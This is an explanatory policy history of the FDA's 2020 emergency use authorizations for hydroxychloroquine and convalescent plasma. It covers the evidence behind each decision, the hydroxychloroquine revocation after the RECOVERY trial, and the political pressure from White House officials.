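Denise Hinton, the FDA's chief scientist, signed the authorization letter. It covered only drugs from the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies. Doctors could prescribe them to adults and adolescents who weighed at least 50 kilograms (about 110 pounds) and were hospitalized with COVID-19, but only when a clinical trial was unavailable or the patient could not feasibly take part in one. The FDA also encouraged hospitals to join randomized controlled trials.

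The conditions on data were weaker. Hospitals had to report adverse events and keep records of the drugs they dispensed. They were also to keep information on patients' outcomes "as feasible", but they did not have to report it, though the FDA could later require outcome reports "if and when a system is established". By 22 May the stockpile had dispensed about 2.4 million seven-day courses of hydroxychloroquine, according to BioCentury, while BARDA had received data on 1,762 patients by 26 May, roughly one for every 1,360 courses. The government learned very little from the distribution, even if many courses sat unused on hospital shelves.

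The authorization had less legal effect than the publicity suggested, because doctors could already prescribe hydroxychloroquine off-label. Fourteen companies made generic versions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020), and patients could get the drug from a pharmacy without being hospitalized.

The EUA made the greatest legal difference for the donated chloroquine, which the FDA had not approved for any use. Bright had objected that it came from factories in India and Pakistan that the FDA had never inspected, and the EUA letter waived the usual manufacturing standards for the products it covered. According to the FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Revocation of the Emergency Use Authorization* (2020), the stockpile had not distributed the chloroquine, as far as the agency knew.

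The EUA gave doctors almost no new freedom to prescribe hydroxychloroquine, but it substantially affected supply because the government had a great deal of the drug to give away. When HHS announced the authorization on 29 March, it also announced that the drug company Sandoz had donated 30 million doses, according to Health Law Daily's *FDA Issues EUA For Hydroxychloroquine, Chloroquine For Coronavirus Treatment* (2020).

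Doctors' freedom to prescribe an approved drug as they saw fit also weakened the EUA's restriction to hospitalized patients. On 4 April Brett Giroir, the assistant secretary for health, told officials to "flood" New York and New Jersey with hydroxychloroquine. When a stockpile official reminded him of the restriction, Giroir replied that the drug had to go to pharmacies too, and that "The EUA matters not" because doctors had this freedom, according to Bright's complaint. He was right about prescribing, but that did not settle whether the government could distribute stockpiled drugs more widely than the FDA's letter allowed. Bright considered the order a violation of the EUA, and says it helped persuade him to give internal emails to a journalist.

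### The authorization as a signal

An authorization can change what doctors and patients believe even when it changes little legally. On 17 March, BARDA's reviewers worried that accepting Bayer's tablets would suggest that the government was unconcerned about the risks. An EUA is a stronger signal than accepting a donation, because the FDA must find that the likely benefits outweigh the risks. Few patients would have known how little evidence that finding required, especially after the president had said that the FDA had approved the drugs.

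Prescriptions for hydroxychloroquine rose by nearly 2,000 percent in March 2020, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, but the FDA's authorization came too late to have caused much of that increase. The agency issued it late on a Saturday night, with two working days left in the month, and Teva was already reporting higher demand four days earlier.

The president's promotion is the most likely main cause, though the figure cannot isolate its effect. Ingraham's broadcasts and news of the French study reached the public in the same week as his "game changer" remark, and on 21 March the CDC published information about the drug as a possible treatment. Some people may also have stocked up because they feared a shortage. Poison centers reported more misuse of hydroxychloroquine during this period. In Arizona, a man died after he and his wife swallowed a form of chloroquine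 meant for aquarium fish, believing it would protect them.

The EUA may have helped keep demand high in April, or made hospitals more comfortable with a treatment they had already adopted. Researchers can't test this with a total for March. They would have to compare prescribing just before and just after 28 March and account for the spread of the epidemic, which was putting more patients in the hospital every day.

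### What other governments did

Regulators elsewhere had the same studies that spring but did not answer to Trump. On 25 March the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency advised doctors to use the drugs for COVID-19 only within a clinical trial until there was clear evidence that they were safe and effective. On 1 April the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the European Union, took a slightly looser position, advising that COVID-19 patients receive the drugs only in trials or under national emergency programs.

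Britain had an advantage because doctors who believed in hydroxychloroquine could enter patients in the University of Oxford's RECOVERY trial, which was testing the drug among other treatments and already enrolling in hospitals around the country. Those patients had a chance of receiving the drug, and their results would help show whether it worked. The United States had no trial of comparable reach in March, which makes the FDA's exception for patients without access to a trial easier to defend.

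France came closer to the American position. In late March, a government decree let hospital doctors give hydroxychloroquine to COVID-19 patients on their own responsibility, after an official advisory council accepted its use in serious cases. The decree also restricted what ordinary pharmacies could dispense, while the FDA had no similar way to block outpatient use. According to the FDA, China and South Korea had also included the drugs in their treatment guidelines by then.

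A government could therefore allow hospitals to use hydroxychloroquine on this evidence without pressure from the White House. But France is an imperfect comparison because it had its own campaign for the drug. Didier Raoult, the microbiologist whose institute in Marseille produced the French study, had become a celebrity, and several politicians had taken up his cause. The British decision is more informative about the evidence, because it shows that a regulator was not obliged to act on it.

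The FDA's decision was within the range of what other countries did, and a commissioner free of pressure might have made it. Bright's account gives reason to doubt that he would have. In it, HHS leaders decided to distribute the drugs while their own scientists were still advising them to wait, and Woodcock proposed an EUA only afterward, to limit the damage. If Bright is right, the government handed out the drugs because of political pressure, and the FDA's staff could decide only how narrowly to do it.

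## How the hydroxychloroquine authorization was revoked and kept revoked

FDA leaders heard doubts about the hydroxychloroquine authorization within weeks. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis reported that on 13 April 2020 Amy Abernethy, the agency's principal deputy commissioner, texted Hahn to warn him that a recent study had found chloroquine potentially unsafe. On 24 April the FDA cautioned the public against using hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine for COVID-19 outside a hospital or clinical trial, because the drugs could cause dangerous heart rhythm problems. The following month, Trump said he was taking hydroxychloroquine to avoid infection.

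The FDA revoked the authorization on 15 June and released a memorandum explaining why. The agency's reviewers had reexamined the evidence from March along with what had appeared since. They now thought that the suggested doses were probably too low to work and that later evidence had not confirmed the early reports of an effect on the virus. American treatment guidelines advised against the drugs outside trials, and a large randomized trial had found no benefit. The reviewers had submitted their analyses of dosing by 15 May and of side effects by 19 May, but the FDA acted only after the trial's results came out in June, which suggests that the trial was decisive.

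### The dose and the virus

In March the FDA had relied partly on laboratory studies of the drugs. Researchers had measured which drug concentration in the fluid around infected cells cut viral growth by half, then predicted that concentrations in a patient's lungs would be far higher.

The FDA's pharmacologists found that this compared the drug in whole lung tissue with the drug in only the fluid around cells in a laboratory dish. Both drugs accumulate inside cells, so whole lung tissue contains a great deal of drug that is not in the fluid around the cells. Cells in a dish absorb the drug too, but the researchers had not counted that portion. A fair comparison would use the fluid in both cases.

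Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 unit of drug in the surrounding fluid halves viral growth in a dish. A patient's lung tissue might contain 50 units in total but only 0.1 in the fluid around its cells. Judged by the total, the dose looks 50 times larger than necessary, when it is actually ten times too small. When the pharmacologists compared concentrations in the fluid instead, those from the suggested doses fell well below the level that stopped the virus in the laboratory.

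Their calculation assumed that cells in the body absorb the drugs about as readily as cells in a dish. They acknowledged that hydroxychloroquine might help by calming the immune system, which would require a lower concentration. But the argument did not depend on new experiments, because they were mostly rereading papers the FDA had used to justify the authorization. Someone could have raised the same objection in March, though the agency had only days to consider the request then.

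The FDA judged that a dose large enough to have a likely effect on the virus would be too toxic. The literature review *Current COVID-19 treatments* summarizes a small trial in which Borba and colleagues gave a high dose of chloroquine to 41 patients with severe COVID-19 and a lower dose to 40. By day 13, 39 percent of the high-dose group had died, compared with 15 percent of the lower-dose group.

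The memorandum also addressed whether the drugs cleared the virus from patients, as the French study had claimed. The best evidence came from Tang and colleagues, who randomly assigned 75 hospital patients to hydroxychloroquine and 75 to standard care alone. The virus became undetectable in 53 of the treated patients, after a median of 8 days, and in 56 of the others, after a median of 7 days. The trial stopped early and was too small to detect a modest effect, but it showed no sign of the rapid clearance that had excited people in March.

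Weaker studies gave conflicting results. In one, patients on hydroxychloroquine took a median of 17 days to clear the virus, compared with 10 days for patients not taking the drug. In another, patients on chloroquine cleared the virus in 3 days, compared with 9 for earlier patients, but the researchers analyzed only the 197 of 233 treated patients who had completed the study. The FDA had assumed in March that less virus would mean better health. By June it had found no consistent effect on the virus and no proof that reducing the virus would help patients.

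The United States had also gained national treatment guidelines, which it lacked in March. On 11 April the Infectious Diseases Society of America recommended the drugs only within a trial and rated the evidence for them "very low". The National Institutes of Health (NIH) published its own guidelines later that month and updated them on 11 June to recommend against the drugs outside trials. The guidelines added little to the scientific case, since they were based on many of the same studies, but they made it harder to argue that the FDA was out of step with the medical profession.

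### The RECOVERY result

Oxford's RECOVERY trial was decisive. Its investigators announced on 5 June that they were closing the hydroxychloroquine arm for lack of benefit, and on 10 June they sent their preliminary figures to Janet Woodcock at the FDA. The trial had randomly assigned 1,542 patients to hydroxychloroquine and 3,132 to usual care. Within 28 days, 25.7 percent of the hydroxychloroquine group and 23.5 percent of the usual-care group had died.

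The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which patients in the two groups died, was 1.11. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio below 1 would favor the drug. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.98 to 1.26. The trial did not prove that hydroxychloroquine was harmful, because chance could explain the extra deaths, but it did rule out a large benefit. Even the most favorable end of the interval implies only about 2 percent fewer deaths, or roughly one death averted for every 200 patients.

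The figures had limitations. Follow-up was complete for just over 80 percent of patients, and the results had not yet appeared in a journal. Doctors and patients also knew who was getting the drug, which can influence judgments such as when to send someone home. The FDA noted that this knowledge matters less when the outcome is death.

*Effect of Hydroxychloroquine in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* (RECOVERY Collaborative Group, 2020) reported the final results, which confirmed the preliminary ones. Researchers later combined the final results with those from other trials.

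| Source | Patients on hydroxychloroquine and in comparison group | Deaths in each group | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECOVERY, preliminary (June 2020) | 1,542 and 3,132 | 25.7% and 23.5% | 1.11 (0.98 to 1.26) |
| RECOVERY, final (October 2020) | 1,561 and 3,155 | 27.0% and 25.0% | 1.09 (0.97 to 1.23) |
| 26 trials combined (2021) | 10,012 in total | Varied by trial | 1.11 (1.02 to 1.20) |

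Patients on hydroxychloroquine were also less likely to leave the hospital alive within 28 days. The RECOVERY Collaborative Group reported that, among patients not on a ventilator at the start, 30.7 percent of the treated group later needed one or died, compared with 26.9 percent of the others, a statistically significant difference.

The combined estimate comes from *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* (Axfors, Schmitt and colleagues, 2021), which pooled published and unpublished trials. It is an odds ratio, a slightly different measure from the RECOVERY figures. Its interval lies entirely above 1, which suggests that hydroxychloroquine slightly increased the risk of death. At RECOVERY's death rate, the estimate would mean about two additional deaths per 100 patients. The four chloroquine trials included only 307 patients, too few to draw a conclusion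 about that drug. A later systematic review, *Efficacy of Ivermectin, Chloroquine/Hydroxychloroquine, and Azithromycin in Managing COVID-19*, found that most of the large late-stage trials showed no significant benefit from either drug.

Defenders of hydroxychloroquine objected that RECOVERY had used too much of it. *Repurposing Chloroquine Against Multiple Diseases With Special Attention to SARS-CoV-2* mentions this criticism and gives the schedule as 800 mg, another 800 mg six hours later, and 400 mg every twelve hours after that. The World Health Organization's Solidarity trial also used relatively high doses, and the two trials together supplied about two thirds of the patients whom Axfors and colleagues studied. High doses could explain a small excess of deaths. The objection is a weaker argument for the drug's effectiveness, because the FDA's pharmacologists had concluded that lower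 doses would not reach the virus. Anyone who favored a lower dose therefore had to suppose that hydroxychloroquine worked in some other way.

### Side effects and missing denominators

The FDA also reviewed reports of harm. By 6 May its staff had found 347 cases involving hydroxychloroquine and 38 involving chloroquine in patients treated for COVID-19. Of these, 109 involved serious heart problems, and 25 of those patients died. Eighty of the 109 had a prolonged QT interval, a delay in the heart's electrical recovery between beats that can lead to a fatal rhythm.

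The reviewers could not calculate rates for these problems or for the 25 deaths, because nobody knew how many people had taken the drugs. They also could not be sure that the drugs were responsible for every case, because 92 of the 109 patients were taking at least one other medicine that prolongs the QT interval. The most common was azithromycin, which the French researchers had promoted in combination with hydroxychloroquine. Only five of all the reports mentioned that the patient had received the drug through the EUA.

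FDA staff looked for better evidence in 11 observational studies of hospital patients but decided the data were too poor to judge effectiveness or safety. They had also reviewed a much larger study in *The Lancet*, which used a multinational registry and linked the drugs to higher mortality. Three of its authors retracted it in early June because they could not verify the data, and the FDA left it out of its reasoning. The revocation therefore did not rest on the retracted study, although some of the drug's supporters suspected that it did.

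RECOVERY's later findings on heart risk were more reassuring than the case reports. The RECOVERY Collaborative Group found a small excess of cardiac deaths, 0.4 percentage points, but no difference in new major disturbances of heart rhythm. The FDA's safety argument was sound mainly because the drug had no benefit, since a rare risk to the heart might be acceptable in a treatment that saved lives.

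### What the authorization failed to record

The EUA might have supplied some of the missing evidence. The original letter had deferred outcome reporting until a system for it existed. An online form titled "Mandatory Patient Outcome Reporting Survey" later appeared, and the fact sheets for doctors made them responsible for completing it, but few did. By late May BARDA had outcomes for only 1,763 patients, one of whom had taken chloroquine, although the stockpile had sent about 2.4 million courses to state and local health authorities.

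The FDA did not know how many courses the states had passed on to hospitals, let alone how many patients had taken one, so it could not calculate a reporting rate. The number of reports therefore does not show that doctors ignored the form in more than 99 percent of cases. The reports were often incomplete, and more than 40 percent did not give the patient's sex.

Of the patients on hydroxychloroquine whose outcomes doctors reported, 31.7 percent died and the rest went home. The death rate was higher than in RECOVERY, but 62 percent of these patients had been severely or critically ill at the start. The death rate could not show whether hydroxychloroquine saved some of them, killed some of them or made no difference. The FDA concluded that it could learn little from so few reports without a comparison group.

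The lack of a comparison group was the more serious problem. RECOVERY had 1,542 patients on hydroxychloroquine, fewer than BARDA had reports for, but it showed whether the drug worked by comparing them with 3,132 similar patients randomly assigned to usual care. If American hospitals had randomized even a small share of the patients who received stockpiled tablets, the government could have had its own answer.

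### Why the same standard now excluded the drug

The FDA applied the same test in June as in March, whether the drug "may be effective", and only the evidence had changed. In March there were no controlled trials of any size, so the agency could base its belief on laboratory work and small studies. By June it had a trial with more than 4,600 patients and could not reasonably ignore it.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, a drug had a 30 percent chance of averting 5 deaths per 100 patients, its side effects caused 1 death per 100, and it was worth using if the chance exceeded 20 percent. A trial should show about 4 fewer deaths per 100 if such a drug worked and 1 more if it did not. RECOVERY found 2.2 more deaths per 100, with a typical chance error of about 1.3. That is close to the result expected from a useless drug and more than six deaths per 100 away from the result expected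 from a working one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, reduces the 30 percent chance that the drug works to less than 1 in 10,000.

A real reviewer would consider more than two possibilities, including a benefit too small for the trial to detect. But the calculation shows why a low standard can still firmly exclude a drug. Weak evidence meets the standard when there is nothing better, but it counts for very little once there is a large randomized trial.

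The FDA treated revoking the authorization as a separate decision from whether research should continue. At the time, an NIH trial called ORCHID was still giving hydroxychloroquine to hospital patients, and its data monitoring committee had recently recommended continuing. The agency explained that the uncertainty that justifies a trial is not enough to justify an EUA. FactCheck.org's *Navarro Doesn’t Give Full Picture On Hydroxychloroquine* (2020) reports that the World Health Organization then suspended the hydroxychloroquine arm of its Solidarity trial on 17 June, and that the NIH stopped ORCHID on 20 June because the drug was very unlikely to help.

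The law did not require the FDA to revoke the authorization, and an official who wanted to keep it could have pointed out that the RECOVERY figures were preliminary and unpublished. Hahn told the House panel that the doctors on the White House's coronavirus task force agreed with the revocation, but others in the White House evidently did not. The day after the revocation, his chief of staff asked the FDA's chief counsel to keep quiet about the White House "being upset" with Hahn.

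As Bridge Michigan pointed out, the revocation applied only to stockpiled drugs for hospital patients, a small part of hydroxychloroquine's use. Doctors could still prescribe the drug off-label. But the revocation, like the authorization, was also a signal. Arkansas and Kansas cited it when they changed their guidance, and Arkansas advised doctors to avoid the drugs for outpatients as well as hospital patients, although RECOVERY had not studied outpatients.

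### The case from Detroit

On 1 July the Henry Ford Health System, a hospital group in the Detroit area, released a study that gave supporters of hydroxychloroquine their best argument. *Treatment with Hydroxychloroquine, Azithromycin, And Combination in Patients Hospitalized with COVID-19* (Arshad, Kilgore and colleagues, 2020) examined the records of 2,541 patients. In the hospital, 13.5 percent of patients who received hydroxychloroquine alone died, compared with 20.1 percent of those who also took azithromycin and 26.4 percent of those who took neither drug. Hydroxychloroquine was still associated with fewer deaths after the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and some signs of severity. When they matched 190 treated patients with 190 similar untreated ones, the risk of death was 51 percent lower in the treated group.

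The researchers attributed the contrast with other studies partly to early treatment, since 91 percent of their treated patients had received the drug within two days of admission. This is plausible in principle, because an antiviral may do more good before the infection has damaged the lungs. It also gave supporters an answer to RECOVERY, which had studied people already ill enough to be in a hospital. Three Republican senators, Ron Johnson, Mike Lee and Ted Cruz, later raised the point in a letter to Hahn. *Johnson, Lee, Cruz Call for Explanation into FDA’s Emergency Use Authorization Decisions* (2020), from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, reproduces the letter. The senators wrote that doctors were concerned the FDA might be causing deaths, and that these doctors had observed that countries such as India and Turkey used the drug widely on outpatients and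 had low death rates.

National death rates are weak evidence because countries also differ in the age of their populations, how they count deaths, and much else. The Detroit study was stronger evidence, but its critics found signs that the untreated patients were sicker from the start. The hospitals had a protocol for prescribing hydroxychloroquine, so doctors must often have had a reason to withhold it, and they did withhold it from some patients with heart problems. University at Albany researchers noted in a letter, reported by KVIA, that the treated patients had fewer risk factors for heart disease.

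The most telling evidence came from intensive care admissions. Among patients who took neither drug, 26.4 percent died but only 15.2 percent entered intensive care, so at least 11 in every 100 died without being admitted there. A commentary published alongside the study argued that doctors had considered many of these patients unsuitable for aggressive treatment, perhaps because they were already close to death. If so, receiving hydroxychloroquine was partly a sign that doctors expected to save the patient.

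Treated patients were also more than twice as likely to receive steroids. RECOVERY had just shown that one steroid, dexamethasone, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen, so steroids might account for some of the apparent benefit. The researchers could match only 190 pairs from more than 2,500 patients. Neil Schluger, who had led another study of the drug, saw this as a sign that the two groups were very different.

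The Detroit researchers could not know whether they had treated patients earlier in the illness than anyone else, because they had not recorded when symptoms began. Other hospitals had given the drug about as soon after admission. In Schluger's study, 86 percent of treated patients had received it within 48 hours of reaching the emergency room, and in a New York study by Eli Rosenberg the median was one day. Neither study found that the drug saved lives. *Hydroxychloroquine and tocilizumab therapy in COVID-19 patients*, a similar analysis of 2,512 patients in a network of 13 hospitals, also found no association between hydroxychloroquine and survival.

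Marcus Zervos, one of the Detroit study's authors, said that it needed confirmation in randomized trials and that nobody should extrapolate the results to patients outside the hospital, according to TribLive. Within days, Henry Ford Health System asked the FDA to authorize hydroxychloroquine for those patients.

### The campaign to restore the authorization

Peter Navarro, the White House trade adviser, led the effort to bring the authorization back. He worked with Steven Hatfill, an adjunct assistant professor at George Washington University who volunteered full-time at the White House. Their main contact at Henry Ford was William O'Neill, a cardiologist and another author of the study. On or about the day after the revocation, a deputy FDA commissioner called O'Neill at Navarro's direction, according to emails that the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis obtained.

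In late June, Hatfill drafted a new EUA request on Navarro's instructions. By his own account, he "selected" Henry Ford to submit it and gave the letter to O'Neill, whom he had already told never to mention his name together with the White House. Hatfill had reason to exaggerate his role when describing it to allies, but other emails show him pressing O'Neill for signatures on 2 July and O'Neill sending the signed request that day. Henry Ford submitted it to the FDA on 6 July. To anyone who did not know its history, it would have looked like an independent appeal from doctors who had studied the drug.

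Public pressure followed at once. On 7 July Navarro told reporters about an "astonishing 50% reduction" in deaths and claimed that 50 studies supported the drug. He did not mention the three randomized trials that had found no benefit in hospital patients. Trump praised the Detroit study on Twitter, tagged the FDA and wrote "Act now". Hatfill wrote an online petition to keep up the pressure, and by his count it attracted 8,000 signatures.

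Hahn told the House panel that Navarro kept insisting that the data supported the drug and that it met the legal standard for an EUA. Hahn agreed that this had probably become inappropriate pressure. Navarro was entitled to argue about the evidence, and the legal standard was loose enough to make his argument defensible. By Hahn's account, it became pressure because Navarro persisted after the evidence had turned against the drug.

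In August, Hatfill proposed to Navarro that the attorney general investigate the NIH panel that wrote the treatment guidelines, which he said would "shut them up for a bit". He suggested that Navarro then call Hahn in and ask him to restore the EUA. Hatfill thought Hahn was weak and would give way, and said the benefits would appear at about the time people began voting. There is no sign that anyone carried out the plan.

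Meanwhile, HHS officials looked for ways to encourage use of hydroxychloroquine without the FDA's authorization. On 28 July the department's general counsel, Robert Charrow, circulated a document explaining that doctors could still prescribe it off-label. This was legally correct, but it let the department promote the drug for a use that its own agency, the FDA, had just found unsupported. One adviser wanted to delete the word "serious" from a warning about adverse events.

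The FDA refused Henry Ford's request on 10 August. The letter came from Peter Stein, the director of its Office of New Drugs, not from Hahn. Henry Ford said the request covered "a segment of COVID-19 patients meeting very specific criteria", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA won’t let Henry Ford use hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 patients*.

RECOVERY alone could not justify the refusal, because the request included prevention and treatment outside the hospital. But supporters had no good evidence for those uses. One randomized trial had found that hydroxychloroquine did not significantly reduce illness in people recently exposed to the virus, though the trial relied mostly on reported symptoms. A trial in Barcelona had also failed to show that the drug prevented infection. If the drug was supposed to work by attacking the virus, the FDA's dosing analysis applied to outpatients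 too. A reviewer could reasonably consider early treatment an open question and still find too little reason to believe it would work.

The revocation may have made that question harder to answer. Axfors and colleagues observed that recruiting for trials of the drug became harder after RECOVERY's result and the FDA's decision. *Navarro Doesn’t Give Full Picture On Hydroxychloroquine* reported that an NIH trial in outpatients had closed in June with only 20 participants. Henry Ford's own trial of the drug as a preventive for frontline workers ended that December without a conclusive result. The combined evidence of 2021 still left it unclear whether the findings applied to outpatients.

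Some supporters decided that the FDA had a hidden motive. Harvey Risch, a professor at Yale, suggested that an EUA for hydroxychloroquine would have barred other drugs and vaccines from emergency authorization, on the grounds that section 564 requires that no adequate alternative be available. Risch misread the statute, which refers to an adequate, *approved* and available alternative. An EUA is not an approval, so authorizing one product does not prevent the FDA from authorizing another. Johnson hinted at drug companies' influence when he opened a Senate hearing in November.

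Hydroxychloroquine's supporters had little success elsewhere. FDAnews' *Court Denies Call for FDA to Approve Hydroxychloroquine Treatment for COVID-19* (2020) reports that a federal court in Michigan refused a physicians' group's demand that the FDA renew the authorization. Appealing to Azar was a more direct option, because as health secretary he held the legal power that the FDA exercised on his behalf. In late August Johnson raised the matter with Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, and reported that Meadows would ask Azar to issue whatever approval HHS could, but no authorization followed. Johnson told Navarro and Hatfill that nobody in the administration except Trump, Meadows and Navarro wanted to be involved with the drug.

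## The convalescent plasma authorization of August 2020

Two days after the FDA refused to restore the hydroxychloroquine authorization, HHS asked it to authorize convalescent plasma, the liquid part of blood donated by people who have recovered from a disease. The FDA did so eleven days later, on 23 August 2020, the day before the Republican National Convention. The scientific case was stronger than the one for hydroxychloroquine in March, and the career official in charge supported the decision. But on 22 August the president had publicly accused the agency of stalling, and the officials who announced the authorization badly exaggerated what plasma could do.

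### The treatment and the Mayo Clinic program

People who recover from an infection carry antibodies, proteins that can attach to a virus and stop it from infecting cells. A transfusion of their plasma gives those antibodies to a patient who has not yet made enough. The German physiologist Emil Behring developed the idea in the 1890s, and doctors have since tried it against influenza, SARS and other infections, although well-controlled studies are rare, according to the FDA's *Clinical Memorandum* (2020). In theory, plasma should work best early in an illness, before the patient's own antibodies appear.

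Kinch's *How Politics Muddied the Waters on a Promising COVID-19 Treatment* traces the American effort to an email list on which Arturo Casadevall of Johns Hopkins University suggested using plasma in early February 2020. Volunteers from the list applied to the FDA in March, hoping to run trials. The agency was more permissive than they expected and let doctors give plasma to very sick patients on compassionate grounds. In early April it started a national expanded access program with the Mayo Clinic.

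Hahn later told the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that the FDA had struggled to persuade academic researchers to run randomized trials, and had set up the program to gather data another way. Kinch recalls that some of plasma's advocates feared that patients who could get plasma by asking for it would not risk being assigned to a comparison group. Both accounts may be true. Trials were slow to start, and the FDA's program made it harder to enroll patients in them.

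The program grew quickly. By 4 August it had enrolled 85,719 patients at 2,738 sites, and doctors had reported treating 56,472 of them, according to HHS's *Emergency Use Authorization Request for Convalescent Plasma*. The program's main purpose was to supply plasma, and its second was to check that transfusions were safe. Effectiveness was only an exploratory question, and the organizers kept data collection light so that busy hospitals would take part.

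The program gave good evidence on safety. Among the first 20,000 patients, fewer than 1 percent had a transfusion reaction and fewer than 1 percent had a blood clot. About 3 percent had a cardiac event, but doctors attributed most of these events to something other than the plasma. Within a week of transfusion, 8.6 percent had died, but nobody could say whether that was high or low, because every patient had received plasma.

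If the organizers had randomly assigned even one in twenty patients to usual care, the comparison group would have had about 2,800 people, nearly as many as the one that settled whether hydroxychloroquine worked in RECOVERY. An infectious disease physician complained in NEJM's *FDA's Emergency Use Authorization for Convalescent Plasma for COVID-19* (2020) that the country had "70,000 anecdotes" instead.

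### From the NIH's objection to the authorization

Robert Kadlec of HHS told the FDA on 31 July that he would soon request an EUA for plasma, and the agency was preparing to grant it around the second week of August. Hahn had already discussed the status of the EUA with Trump. He and Peter Marks, the career scientist who directed the FDA's biologics center, had also discussed the schedule with officials in Jared Kushner's White House office.

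HHS filed the request on 12 August. Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, and other health officials objected that there was too little evidence that plasma worked, and the FDA decided to gather more before acting. The NIH director is one of the FDA's official advisers on EUAs, but Paul Alexander, an adviser in HHS's public affairs office, complained in an email that the NIH had "stepped out of their lane" (Mezher, 2021, *Trump HHS advisor pressured FDA, says House subcommittee*).

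Hahn told the House panel about a White House meeting at which Collins said that Trump had expressed "dismay" over the NIH "potentially putting up roadblocks". Press reports gave a blunter version, in which Trump told Collins that his polling numbers looked good but "you doctors are killing me!" and demanded an authorization by Friday 21 August, before the convention. Those words rest on the press reports alone. The texts and emails that the panel obtained do show that political appointees were watching the date:

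- **19 August:** Alexander sends Hahn a table of plasma studies "to help give us cover in our decisions".
- **21 August:** Hahn's chief of staff texts the FDA's chief counsel that she would like to tell Mark Meadows at the White House that "it's done". Marks tells Hahn that he expects the results of a new analysis by Sunday 23 August.
- **22 August:** Trump accuses the "deep state" at the FDA of delaying vaccines and treatments until after the election, and tags Hahn's Twitter account. Hahn asks the vice president's chief of staff for advice and then calls Trump.

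Hahn recalled telling the president that "we either were nearing a decision or had made a decision". That evening Marks emailed him the results of the new analysis and said that the EUA should be signed by morning. HHS amended its request on 23 August, and the FDA authorized plasma for hospitalized COVID-19 patients the same day.

### What the FDA's reviewer found

A reviewer in the FDA's blood products office wrote the agency's memorandum. The agency blacked out the reviewer's name when it released the document. The reviewer considered four kinds of evidence: past use of plasma against related viruses, animal experiments, published studies of COVID-19 patients, and the Mayo program.

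Animal studies supported the theory. Mice that received human plasma a day before infection cleared the virus faster and did not lose weight. Patients, however, usually receive plasma many days after infection.

Only two randomized trials had reported results, and both had stopped early. In Wuhan, 27 of 52 patients who received plasma improved, compared with 22 of 51 who did not receive it, a difference that chance could easily explain. These patients had been ill for a median of 30 days, too long to test a treatment that ought to work early. In a Dutch trial, 6 of 43 patients who received plasma died, compared with 11 of 43 who did not receive it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, the effect almost disappeared, and the estimate was very uncertain. The researchers had stopped the trial because most patients already had plenty of their own antibodies.

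Observational studies were more encouraging. Salazar and colleagues matched 136 plasma recipients with 543 other patients and found that 3.7 percent of the recipients died within 28 days, compared with 7.6 percent of the others. Chance could explain the overall difference, though the gap was wider among patients who received strong plasma early. The reviewer cautioned that unrecorded differences between patients could have biased these studies. COVID-19 death rates had also been falling for reasons nobody fully understood, which would make any treatment look better if its recipients fell ill later than the comparison group.

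The most important evidence came from the Mayo program. Hospitals had not needed to measure antibodies before a transfusion, so patients received plasma of widely varying strength. Scientists from the FDA and the Mayo Clinic later compared 4,330 patients by the antibody levels in the plasma they had received. They classed plasma as strong, or "high titer", if it still blocked half of the infections in a laboratory test after being diluted roughly 250-fold.

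Kinch argues that this comparison was in effect a randomized, blinded study, because neither doctors nor patients knew how strong the plasma was. Doctors therefore could not have saved the strong plasma for the patients they expected to survive, which removes the bias that spoiled the Detroit hydroxychloroquine study. But the assignment still was not random, and both the strength of donated plasma and the quality of hospital care may have varied by region or month.

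Across all the patients, those who received strong plasma were no more likely to survive the first week than those who received weak plasma. Patients on ventilators also did no better. Among patients not on ventilators, about two thirds of the total, 11 percent died after strong plasma and 14 percent after weak plasma. The scientists had planned to examine that group separately. They then looked at a subset of that group that they had not planned to examine: patients under 80 who had received plasma within 72 hours of diagnosis. In this subset, 6.3 percent died after strong plasma and 11.3 percent after weak plasma.

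The more ways researchers divide their patients, the more likely they are to find a large difference by luck. The FDA memorandum reports that chance alone would produce a difference that large 0.08 percent of the time, while HHS's request gives 0.8 percent for what appears to be the same comparison. If the scientists had ten independent subgroups to choose from, the chance that at least one would show so strong a result by luck is less than 1 percent using the FDA's figure and about 8 percent using HHS's.

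The comparison also lacked untreated patients, so it could not show whether plasma helped or harmed. If 11.3 percent of similar patients would have died without plasma, then strong plasma would have saved 5 lives per 100 patients and weak plasma none. But if only 6.3 percent would have died without it, strong plasma would have done nothing and weak plasma would have killed 5 patients per 100. Harm is the less likely explanation, though not an absurd one. HHS listed a theoretical risk that antibodies could make the infection worse, and considered this less likely with strong plasma. The FDA reviewer had seen no clear sign of this effect in patients.

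### How the FDA applied "may be effective"

The reviewer concluded that plasma met the "may be effective" standard and that its likely benefits outweighed its risks, but that randomized trials were still needed for a definitive answer. Plasma with high antibody levels gave better results in some patients than plasma with low levels, which suggested that the antibodies had an effect. This was consistent with the animal experiments and with how plasma was thought to work.

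The low risk of transfusion also made the test easier to pass. If we ignore any delay to trials, the earlier calculation implies that a treatment that kills 1 patient in 1,000 and, if it works, saves 3 in 100 (invented figures) needs only about a 3 percent chance of working to pass. A reasonable reader of the evidence could easily have put plasma's chance above that.

The scope of the authorization is harder to defend. The FDA allowed plasma for all hospitalized patients, including those on ventilators, for whom its own analysis had found no benefit. The reviewer reasoned that this finding was not strong enough to rule out a benefit. The agency also allowed weak plasma if blood banks labeled it, and left doctors to decide whether to use it. Yet the main evidence that plasma worked was that strong plasma seemed to do better than weak. In support of allowing weak plasma, the reviewer cited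 older experience and studies that had not separated the two, and noted that no fully validated test could yet tell them apart.

The FDA was also partly reviewing its own work. Its scientists had helped produce the antibody analysis, which HHS submitted as the applicant. An FDA reviewer then assessed the analysis and acknowledged the agency's role in it. Few people outside the government could have done the analysis so quickly, but the arrangement left the NIH as the main independent critic inside the government.

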